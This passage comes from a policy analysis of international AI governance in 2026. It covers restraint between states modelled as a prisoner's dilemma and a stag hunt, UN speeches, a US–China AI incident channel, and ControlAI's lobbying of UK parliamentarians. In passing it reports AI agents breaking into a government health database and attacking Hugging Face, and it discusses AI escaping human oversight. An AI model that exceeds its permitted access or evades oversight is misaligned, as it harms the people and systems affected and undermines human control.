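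Being vague has helped the organisers so far, and they can reasonably say that diplomats should work out the details. They cite the landmine treaty as proof that middle powers and civil society can make binding law without the largest military powers. But that campaign had a specific weapon to ban from the start. The treaty also protected people in the countries that joined, because their own armies stopped laying mines. A ban on uncontrollable AI would protect its members much less if the United States and China did not join and their companies kept building it.

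Negotiators would also have to decide whom to inspect. Journalists, courts and victims can often discover that a police force is tracking people's faces, but only someone with access to a developer's computers can find out whether an unreleased model has begun to improve itself. A government that hosts no major AI company would give up little by accepting inspections of developers, and could still refuse any limit on its own police.

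## Which framings build or erode trust between states?

A government that holds back its AI developers risks letting a rival take the lead. Two governments can both prefer mutual restraint to a race and still end up racing, because neither is sure the other will hold back. Campaigners who want an international agreement therefore have to do more than convince each government that AI is dangerous. Each government must also believe that the other is convinced, or be able to detect cheating.

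### A two-state example

Suppose states A and B must each decide whether to hold back the most dangerous kinds of AI development or race. The numbers below are only illustrative. Higher is better, and A's result comes first in each cell.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If state B holds back, state A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1, when they could have both held back and got 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't help, because a state that believed its rival's promise would still gain by racing.

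Now suppose both governments come to believe that a race could cause a disaster that hurts everyone, whoever started it. We can represent this by subtracting 2 points from each state's score whenever at least one of them races.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B holds back, A now prefers to hold back too, because 3 is better than 2. If B races, A still prefers to race, because it faces the danger anyway and would rather not fall behind as well. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Both states may hold back or both may race, depending on what each expects of the other.

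How confident A must be that B will hold back depends on the shared loss from a race. If *d* is that loss and *p* is the probability A assigns to B holding back, A's expected payoff is 3*p* − *d*(1 − *p*) from holding back and (4 − *d*)*p* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *p*) from racing. Holding back is better when *p* is greater than 1/*d*. If the shared loss is 2, A must think B more likely than not to hold back. If it is 5, any probability above 20 per cent is enough. If it is 1 or less, A has no reason to hold back even if it trusts B completely.

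A warning about shared danger can therefore change what two governments do, but only if both accept it and each knows that the other does. If only government A accepts it, A will expect government B to race and will race too.

Verification can help where the warning fails. Suppose inspectors have some chance of detecting a secret racer early enough for the other state to catch up, in which case both get the result of a mutual race. The table shows how much this reduces A's need to rely on trust.

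| Shared loss from a race | Chance of catching a cheat | Confidence A needs that B will hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | No level is enough |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | 80% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 17% |
| 2 | 80% | 6% |

Two governments that see no danger in AI could still agree to limits on it if they valued the result and could usually catch cheating. Without inspections, they would have no reason to keep to the agreement.

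Real governments choose repeatedly, so they can hold back for a while, watch the other side and respond. That makes cooperation easier than if they chose only once. But a government that thinks the first country to build superintelligence will dominate all the others may not expect a second chance.

### How governments answered four framings

Governments mentioned AI in 128 of 194 statements during the UN General Assembly's opening week in September 2026, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). These figures count every mention of AI, including those by speakers who dismissed its danger.

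| Framing | What it changes in the two-state example | Governments that welcomed it | Governments that resisted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A race to be won | Raises the prize for winning alone | United States | China, Brazil |
| A danger common to all | Raises the shared loss | France, Britain, China in general terms | United States, Nigeria |
| Fairness in who makes the rules | Makes restraint more acceptable to countries that are behind | Barbados, South Africa, Pakistan, China | None openly |
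| Global governance | Could provide an outside inspector | China, Türkiye, France | United States, Argentina |

#### A race to be won

President Trump told the Assembly on 22 September that whoever wins in AI wins overall, and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. He also mocked warnings that AI could kill everyone. In the example's terms, he put a high value on winning alone and a low value on the shared loss, the combination least favourable to restraint.

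Trump asked people to call AI "superintelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. American officials now use "superintelligence" for AI in general, so campaigners who ask them to prohibit it in the narrower sense may seem to want a ban on all AI.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, replied at the Security Council the next day, accusing "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to keep their technological edge in a quest for "digital hegemony", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. President Xi Jinping was milder at the White House on 24 September. Financial Express' *US-China talks* reports that he described economic competition as a race in which each side tries to catch up with the other and nobody has to lose.

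Talk of a race also encourages other countries to join in. French President Macron acknowledged that a global race to build frontier models was under way and said France would take part, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Each country that joins is another government whose restraint the others would have to trust or check.

#### A danger common to all

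A week earlier, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had told reporters, "The world cannot afford a race to the bottom on AI safety," according to Boston 25 News. He wanted the countries at the frontier of AI to make contact, exchange information and agree on some common guardrails.

France put the same idea to the Security Council at a briefing on 23 September, arguing that AI is a matter of international security because it puts dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise within more people's reach. The Center on International Cooperation describes the briefing as the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

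Yoshua Bengio told the Council that no country could contain the risks alone. He asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman also wanted rapid incident reporting and common standards. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

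Britain and France responded by calling for international rules. Michael Kratsios of the White House did not, though he told the Council that the United States was testing new models with their developers and coordinating repairs to software flaws. He accepted that governments should manage some dangers, but thought each country should do so at home.

Nigeria's government, which has no frontier developers to protect, also resisted the warnings. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) quotes the country's vice president, Kashim Shettima: "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He then mentioned health care, education and farming. A country still waiting for AI's benefits in those areas can see restraint as a sacrifice that others want it to make.

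#### Fairness in who makes the rules

Many developing countries said they would support rules only if they had a part in writing them. Barbados' prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that AI would affect every state, so every state should have the chance to shape the rules. South Africa asked for an African role and pointed to the continent's minerals. The Democratic Republic of Congo also linked AI infrastructure to minerals, including its cobalt. These countries have few advanced models to restrain, but the materials used in hardware give them some bargaining power.

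Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, came closest to stating conditions for accepting a slowdown. He took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but told the Security Council that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". A campaign for a pause could address this concern by also asking for shared access to existing, well-tested systems. If it asks only for a halt, countries that are behind may conclude that the leading countries want to keep their advantage.

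China also presents AI as a question of fairness. Fu said that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. This argument appeals to developing countries and suits the Chinese government, which American export controls have cut off from the best chips. It can bring more countries into an agreement, but it does not by itself assure the United States that China would comply.

#### Global governance

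The United States has rejected the framing of "global governance" two years running. At the 2025 Assembly, Kratsios said the United States would "totally reject" centralised international control of AI (Axios, 2025). In 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, he told the Security Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts Trump's position with even Xi's. But the United States was not quite alone, because Argentina's President Milei also opposed regulating AI in advance.

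China took the opposite side. CNews' *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026) reports that Fu asked for a consensus-based global system with technical standards and emergency measures to be set up as soon as possible. China's foreign ministry supports the UN as the main channel for AI governance, according to Global Times' *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*.

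China risks little by making these statements. In a system that needs consensus, any major power can block a rule it dislikes, and China could call for such a system knowing that the United States would refuse. Like the United States, China did not sign the 22 leaders' statement on frontier AI. Accepting foreign inspectors at a Chinese developer would be much better evidence that China is willing to hold back.

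Wording still matters, because American officials objected most strongly to international control. They had already proposed one of the practical measures Bengio and Altman requested, but only to China.

### The US–China arrangement on AI incidents

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 September, after meeting China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York, that he had proposed a system for the US and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* adds that the two countries' presidents had discussed an official AI dialogue in May but had not set one up.

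Xi then made a state visit to Washington. By 26 September, both governments had announced a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods* (2026) reports that the White House also described a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next round expected by November.

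Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* describes how one government could use such a channel to warn the other that a rogue AI was operating, or that an autonomous system had done something that looked like an attack. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital network, for instance, a quick message might persuade Beijing that the American government had not ordered it.

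Neither government would have to give up any capability, so the channel is useful even to countries that keep racing. That probably made it easier to agree on than a limit on training models. For the same reason, the agreement is weak evidence about whether either country would hold back.

The governments did not explain what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or which agencies would use it, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. Trump said that he and Xi had not spent much time on AI, and had spent most of it on his new name for the technology. He also ruled out sharing American advances with China.

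A government also can't pass on a warning it hasn't received, so the channel will depend on rules that make companies report incidents quickly to their own governments. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had internal alerts weeks before the public learned anything. The Straits Times notes that the arrangement doesn't include private companies, which has raised doubts about how well it would work.

#### What happened in November

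On 10 November, Bessent added that he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not cover who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

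Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set up minimum guardrails, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it.

Bessent described a more specific understanding the next day. He said both leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him more fully as saying that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The Chinese account was broader. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asks for coordination against AI's safety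 risks and for AI to remain under human control, without mentioning the military.

If Bessent's account is right, the understanding goes beyond the two countries' 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean that an officer makes each decision or only that an officer watches a screen. Neither side has announced a way to check.

A US-China channel on AI would be most valuable during a crisis, which is also when either government might be tempted to cut it off. China suspended a military hotline with the US in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but then made little use of it. Their military officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to work on better crisis communication.

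Trump and Xi expect to meet again this month at the G20 summit in Miami. A published definition of an incident, or the names of the offices that will handle alerts, would show that officials have begun to build the channel.

#### Did outside groups help?

The published accounts describe no direct role for civil society in the negotiations. They credit Bessent with the proposal, which he made three days before Bengio and the company chiefs addressed the Security Council, so their speeches can't have prompted it. Tom's Hardware does report that analysts and experts in both countries had already called for such a system. Their calls may have made the idea familiar to officials, but the Hugging Face attack had also given both governments an obvious reason to want one.

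Companies had better access. Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos attended the White House dinner for Xi, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Nobody has shown that they influenced the terms either. Guterres wants any future world summit on AI to include scientists and civil society as well as governments and companies, but he has not set a date.

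### Scientists who meet before diplomats do

Experts from rival countries can also prepare agreements through track-two dialogue, unofficial talks meant to inform official diplomacy. Participants don't speak for their governments, so they can test an idea without committing anyone to it. American and Soviet scientists began doing this at the Pugwash conferences in 1957. They discussed the dangers of missile defences there years before their governments limited such defences by treaty in 1972.

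The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the best-known track-two talks on extreme risks from AI. They bring together senior computer scientists and governance specialists, mainly from China, North America and Europe. Leading participants have included Bengio, Stuart Russell, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Participants in the first four meetings issued joint statements.

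| Meeting | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Registration of models above a set level of capability; at least a third of developers' AI research spending to go on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines against unapproved self-copying or self-improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, serious autonomous cyberattacks, and deceiving designers or regulators |
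| Venice, September 2024 | Agreements on emergency preparedness, including incident reporting; evidence from developers that their systems are safe; research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety assurances from developers before deployment; red lines that others can verify; research on systems that are safe by design |

Such meetings can affect both quantities in the two-state example. A Chinese scientist who hears an American colleague describe the same fear has some evidence that both sides consider the shared loss large. Participants can also work on verification, which helps governments that remain suspicious. But the participants chose to attend, and they probably worry more about AI than the officials who would decide whether to hold back.

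The evidence that officials used the statements is mostly circumstantial. The Venice group recommended incident reporting two years before the US and China announced their channel, and the Beijing group listed red lines 18 months before the Global Call for AI Red Lines. But officials could have got the same ideas elsewhere. Incident reporting, for example, is standard in aviation and nuclear power.

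Participants' access is better documented than their influence. Bengio now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel and has briefed the Security Council. Xi sent Yao a letter of praise in June 2024, though it concerned his teaching and research. Showing influence would require an official's testimony, a negotiating paper that borrowed the scientists' wording, or a record of a briefing that changed a government's position.

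The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have also run unofficial talks since 2019 on AI and international security, including military uses. In 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons. The expert talks may have helped make that agreement possible, but both governments already had strong reasons of their own to want it.

Unofficial meetings can't make up for a government that stays away. Axios reported that AI Safety Connect, an event on red lines held during the UN's 2025 session, had speakers from Chinese, Canadian and Singaporean safety institutes but no American officials.

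### Does invoking a rival make agreement harder?

Because politicians pay attention to threats from rival countries, campaigners who want a hearing in Washington may warn that China could steal an American model, use AI for cyberattacks or build superintelligence first. Critics object that these campaigners win attention by making China look untrustworthy, and then ask the same politicians to make an agreement with it.

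The two-state example suggests two ways this could happen. American politicians might come to think China is less likely to hold back, and they might value winning more. Chinese officials who heard the same speeches could reasonably suspect that a proposal to slow down was meant to preserve the American lead.

The clearest recent example comes from a company chief rather than a campaigner. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called for slower development on safety grounds but also said a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the US and the world". The Straits Times reports that Beijing says it takes safety seriously but objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. Tom's Hardware describes China as wary of calls for a slowdown for the same reason.

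People who want faster development can also use the argument. CNews reports that some of them in the United States call losing to China an existential danger in itself, because it could end America's status as a superpower. A campaigner who tells a senator that a Chinese lead would be disastrous will struggle to explain why America should slow down.

But hostile language did not rule out agreement between the United States and China that autumn. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by harvesting their output, and Beijing called the charge groundless. Eighteen days later, the two governments had agreed on the incident channel. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries protested. The presidents still discussed AI safety in Shenzhen three days later.

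None of the announced terms limits how capable either country's AI may become, and mistrust should matter most for limits of that kind. So the objection may apply to a pause but not to incident alerts. Nobody has measured how much campaigners' language adds to mistrust, but it probably adds less than chip controls and accusations of theft. Beijing would face both even if every campaigner stopped mentioning China.

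The Cold War shows that states can agree to real arms limits while distrusting each other. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire in 1983 and signed a treaty with it in 1987 to eliminate a whole class of missiles. He could defend the treaty to American sceptics because it provided for on-site inspections. Inspectors could count missiles and watch crews destroy them, but they would find it much harder to detect a secret training run or a copied model.

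Campaigners can mention China without making a pause impossible if they ask for limits that also bind American companies and that each side can check. The claim that China will cheat then supports inspections, but without a proposal for verification it mainly supports building faster.

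## Can briefing legislators one by one build a coalition?

Governments are less likely to propose limits on AI in international forums if nobody in their own parliaments asks for them. In Britain, ControlAI has tried to create that demand by meeting parliamentarians one at a time. By May 2026, 125 had signed its statement. The campaign is better documented than most lobbying, although nearly all the figures come from ControlAI or people who work with it.

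### A statement with the word "extinction" in it

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* pairs the experts' 2023 warning about extinction with a warning about security, and asks the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation. It also praises specialised AI, such as systems that advance science and medicine, for boosting growth and public services.

The wording makes the statement easier to sign than the word "extinction" suggests. Signatories say only that experts have warned of extinction, which is true whether or not the experts are right. Their own claim is about security, which parliamentarians discuss all the time. The praise for specialised AI protects them from being called anti-technology. The promise of regulation comes from Labour's 2024 election manifesto, so a Labour MP can sign without opposing the party's programme, and a Conservative can sign to point out that Labour hasn't delivered.

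ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. Leticia García Martínez, who leads its work with UK parliamentarians, says conversations turned to a prohibition as members came to understand the issue. But the statement doesn't mention a prohibition, so the number of signatories doesn't show how many parliamentarians would vote for one.

When ControlAI first showed the text to some MPs and parliamentary staffers, they all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez admits in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she sometimes believed them. They were wrong, but ControlAI didn't test a version that mentioned only security, so we don't know whether that would have attracted more signatures or fewer.

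### From cold contact to signature

ControlAI's campaign has five stages: contact, briefing, signature, public statement and parliamentary action. It began with no contacts in Parliament. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), García Martínez writes that she first looked for members with an interest in AI, but this was slow and reached few people. Writing to members she had no connection with worked better than she expected, provided she kept following up. Some members thanked her for the reminders.

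She estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of a chatbot. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems, so offices rarely have anyone with time to research AI.

A briefing lasts about 45 minutes, and two ControlAI staff usually attend. García Martínez begins with the 2023 extinction statement and its list of signatories. If she began by simply saying that AI could cause extinction, the listener would ask her to prove it, and she thinks a campaign adviser lacks the authority to do that alone. After showing the names, she can ask what worries these people and explain how developers train AI systems whose inner workings they don't understand. She compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft,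 which makers must show to be safe before the public uses them. She also brings press cuttings and a YouGov poll for ControlAI in which 87 per cent of Britons wanted developers to prove their systems are safe before release.

Some listeners object that company chiefs exaggerate the danger to attract investors. García Martínez replies that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to criticise their companies. One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any dangerous project. Another interrupted her to ask what they could do about the problem, so García Martínez now suggests practical steps earlier in the meeting.

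At the end of a briefing, ControlAI asks for a signature and often for an introduction to a colleague. It publishes the names of supporters and encourages them to speak in debates, question ministers and propose legislation. García Martínez found that a background in computer science, or a child who works in technology, affected members' reactions more than party did, despite having expected Labour and Conservative members to react differently. The signatories range from John McDonnell on Labour's left to Sir Desmond Swayne on the Conservative right, and include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI.

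#### Did support spread by itself?

According to García Martínez, the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win, because signing felt riskier when hardly anyone else had done it. Support then grew steadily with each round of briefings. After 40 or 50 signatures, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and she wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster".

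The published totals support her account until the end of 2025. By mid-May of that year, ControlAI had briefed just over 70 parliamentarians, and about one in three, or roughly 23, had signed. The number of signatories passed 100 by December, growing by about 11 a month. It then took until 5 May 2026 to reach 125, or about five a month. At the end of July, supporters were still saying "over 125". ControlAI may have run out of members who were easy to persuade, or turned its attention to legislation.

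García Martínez also credits events outside the campaign. Sexualised deepfakes led some parliamentarians to doubt that existing laws were good enough, and they then wanted to know more about AI, including the harms it might cause in future.

### What the numbers show

The fullest assessment of the campaign is a study on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good effectively. lgonza and a co-author wrote it as members of Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI. Some ControlAI staff founded Torchbearer and belong to it, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on a draft. The study discloses all this, invites criticism, and recommends that donors give ControlAI more money.

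Of the 125 signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. The other 32 belonged to the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. ControlAI had between 9 and 15 full-time staff in this period, about three of whom worked directly with UK parliamentarians as advisers.

The study dates the start of the campaign to December 2024, 16 months before the May 2026 count. Gaining 125 signatories in 16 months works out to about 94 a year, or 31 for each of the three advisers. But García Martínez says ControlAI began briefing parliamentarians in September 2024 and did so systematically from November. The result also depends on whether the devolved legislatures are included.

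| Signatories counted | Starting month | Signatories a year | Per adviser a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 125 | December 2024 | 94 | 31 |
| All 125 | November 2024 | 88 | 29 |
| All 125 | September 2024 | 79 | 26 |
| 93 at Westminster | December 2024 | 70 | 23 |

The study also says that ControlAI has reached about 8.9 per cent of all parliamentarians, which seems too high. The UK has 650 MPs, roughly 800 peers and, at the time of the count, 279 members of devolved legislatures, so 125 signatories is closer to 7 per cent. The higher figure would be about right if the study had divided signatories from every legislature by the membership of Westminster alone.

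ControlAI reports that 48.5 per cent of the parliamentarians it met who did not already support the cause signed afterwards. This conversion rate excludes anyone who signed without a meeting. ControlAI held a little over 160 meetings, and even if every one had been a first briefing for someone undecided, that rate would have produced only about 80 signatures. A third or more of the 125 signatories therefore probably signed by some other route, for example by replying to an email.

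Pressure from constituents explains few of these signatures. ControlAI's UK subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails through its website, and the study estimates that these won between five and ten supporters. Encouragement from colleagues may account for more of the signatures than constituent pressure does.

A rate of nearly one in two is impressive, but the rest of Parliament might not sign at the same rate after a briefing. Members chose whether to accept the invitation, and those already uneasy about AI were probably more likely to accept. Some might have signed after reading a one-page letter. ControlAI has no comparison group of similar members it left alone, so nobody can say how many signatures the meetings themselves added.

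### Is it faster than other campaigns?

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, and concluded that it was at or near the top for speed of recruitment. They chose well-known and fairly successful campaigns, which makes the comparison harder for ControlAI. The annual averages below follow from the study's totals.

| Campaign | What supporters did | Supporters | Time | Average a year | Staff working on Parliament |
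|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signed a statement on AI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 94 | About 3 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | Signed a Commons motion for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 |
| People's Pledge | Backed a referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 | 3–5 |
| Zero Hour | Backed a climate and nature bill | 192 MPs, 54 peers | 5.5 years | 45 | 1–2 |
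| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Signed letters against net zero policies | About 50 | 3 years | 17 | 0.5–2, informal |
| Conservative Environment Network | Joined a group of like-minded MPs | 130 at its peak | 15 years | 9 | 3–5 |
| Results UK | Joined cross-party groups that the charity supports | 375 | 40 years | 9 | 6–8 |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | Signed an online pledge | 1,152 local councillors | 2 months | Not comparable | 1–3 |
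| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | Promised to vote with the climate in mind | 223,737 voters | 12 months | Not comparable | Unknown |

The Big Ask recruited faster than ControlAI, though with several times as many staff. ControlAI's lead over the other campaigns depends on counting peers and members of devolved legislatures. ControlAI had signed up about 46 MPs, or 35 a year. Zero Hour averaged the same number a year with one or two people working on Parliament, and the People's Pledge recruited 87 MPs in about 12 months. The distinction between peers and MPs matters because peers never face voters, so signing a statement about extinction is less risky for them.

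Comparing averages over different lengths of time is also misleading. A campaign usually persuades the most willing people first, so ControlAI's first 16 months should look better than another group's 15 or 40 years. The study would be more convincing if it compared the first 16 months of each campaign.

The campaigns also asked for different things. The Big Ask sought MPs' signatures on an early day motion, a Commons petition that commits an MP to almost nothing. The study rates ControlAI's request as "high" in commitment, the same as Zero Hour's. That rating is generous, because Zero Hour's supporters endorsed a particular bill, while ControlAI's endorsed a general promise that the governing party had already made. An MP who signed ControlAI's statement risked ridicule more than a conflict with the party whips.

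The other campaigns had advantages that ControlAI lacked. A wealthy Labour donor chaired the People's Pledge, Boris Johnson signed within ten days, and a poll before the launch found that 61 per cent of the public already wanted a referendum. Zero Hour started after Parliament had declared a climate emergency. According to the study, when ControlAI started, the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction from AI was Ted Lieu, a US congressman.

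The numbers therefore show that a few people without connections can gather dozens of parliamentary supporters for an unfamiliar cause in little over a year, but not that this is the fastest or cheapest way to do it. The Big Ask also secured legislation, which ControlAI hasn't. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign began, and it became law in 2008.

### The other people talking to the government

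AI companies were lobbying the government throughout the same period. lgonza and a co-author counted ministers' AI-related meetings from October 2024 to December 2025, using official disclosures. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, held 314, about five a week. Industry participants in those meetings outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, had 37 meetings with the department's ministers, while everyone outside industry combined had 28. ControlAI had none with the department's ministers and about one across the whole government.

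The ratio shows whom ministers heard from. It can't be compared with ControlAI's 160 briefings, because those were mostly with backbench MPs and peers, who don't have to disclose whom they meet. Companies may have met hundreds of backbenchers too. The count also leaves out special advisers, informal contacts and most of the work of companies' own lobbyists. Ministers also have ordinary reasons to meet AI companies, such as a planned data centre, and a meeting doesn't prove that a company got what it wanted.

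Still, the figures point to a weakness in ControlAI's approach. Ministers decide which bills the government introduces and how most of the governing party's MPs will vote. A coalition of backbenchers and peers can put a subject on Parliament's agenda, but it can change the law only if ministers agree or many of those MPs rebel.

### From signatures to bills

Supporters began raising superintelligence in Parliament within about a year. Members of the House of Lords discussed it in two debates in January 2026, one of them specifically about an international moratorium. According to a House of Lords Library briefing, the other began with a question about a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, that autonomous AI systems might one day evade human control. A warning from an intelligence chief gave peers a respectable reason to discuss a subject that many people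 associate with films.

One peer mentioned the film *Ex Machina*, in which an AI resists being switched off. According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), he asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban. These requests go well beyond ControlAI's statement.

Ministers remained cautious. Baroness Lloyd had said in a written answer that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", but that existing rules already applied to AI (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). When Lord Hunt, one of ControlAI's signatories, asked about regulation on 26 January, she replied that people still disagreed about what superintelligence is and whether anyone can build it (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

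#### The "kill switch" amendment

The campaign's first attempt at legislation was New Clause 12, an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed ControlAI's statement, drafted it with ControlAI's help and tabled it on 18 March 2026. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, co-sponsored it. Even if all 11 had also signed the statement, they would be less than a quarter of the MPs who had.

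Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) gives the full text of NC12, which would have let the government take "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre or an AI system running in one. A minister could use them only if there were reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important network, and that this posed a catastrophic risk to infrastructure, national security or human life. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days. Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment and rehearse a shutdown. If the government stepped in to enforce these duties, a company could go to the High Court.

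Amendment NC12 doesn't contain the word "extinction". It mentions superintelligence only near the end, in a list of possible causes of an emergency that ministers would have to report on every six months. It describes superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says this could have become the first legal definition of the term.

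Sobel presented the amendment as a matter of security and sovereignty. In Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), he told the Commons that Britain has no big red button to shut down a dangerous data centre. He said his amendment would cover both AI-driven cyberattacks and the development of superintelligence in UK data centres.

The text seems narrower than that. It covers AI systems available to essential services or to a substantial number of people in Britain, so it might not cover a model that a company was still testing in private. OpenAI was still testing its agents in private when they attacked Hugging Face the following month. The power would also be useless against a system running in another country.

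The Commons discussed NC12 on 16 June but never voted on it. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists three other amendments that went to a vote that day, all of which the government defeated by more than 80 votes. MPs then passed the bill without NC12. Without a vote on NC12, nobody knows how many of ControlAI's signatories would have defied their party leaders to support it.

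The idea survived in the House of Lords. In July, after the Hugging Face attack, Sobel used PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* to ask peers to take it up. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who had signed ControlAI's statement, proposed a similar amendment in September, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The main objection in the article was that a kill switch would leave Britain dependent on foreign technology.

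#### A bill to ban superintelligence

On 8 September 2026, Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in the UK. ControlAI wrote it with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The bill would require the government to monitor and restrict work that could lead to superintelligence, and to seek a worldwide ban. Offenders could face a large fine or prison.

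According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the bill defines superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage the UK's security because it can displace, get round or disable the authorities. This definition avoids having to measure intelligence, but it makes the bill hard to enforce. It would be unsafe to wait and see whether a system can disable the government, so regulators would have to rely on the rules about earlier stages of development.

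The government refused to support the bill, saying that a ban was not the "right approach", but it was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Without government support, the bill is very unlikely to pass, because Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, and Parliament gives little time to bills that MPs bring forward without the government. Sobel had said in July that his bill might not produce an international agreement by itself but would force the government to face the threat.

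#### The government's own amendment

In October, ministers proposed their own changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) reports that the government announced on 12 October that it would consider stronger protection against AI for hospitals, utilities and other essential services, and look at ways to report near misses. A week later, the government tabled an amendment to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the new powers much more broadly, as letting the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

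| Measure | What it would do | Position |
|---|---|---|
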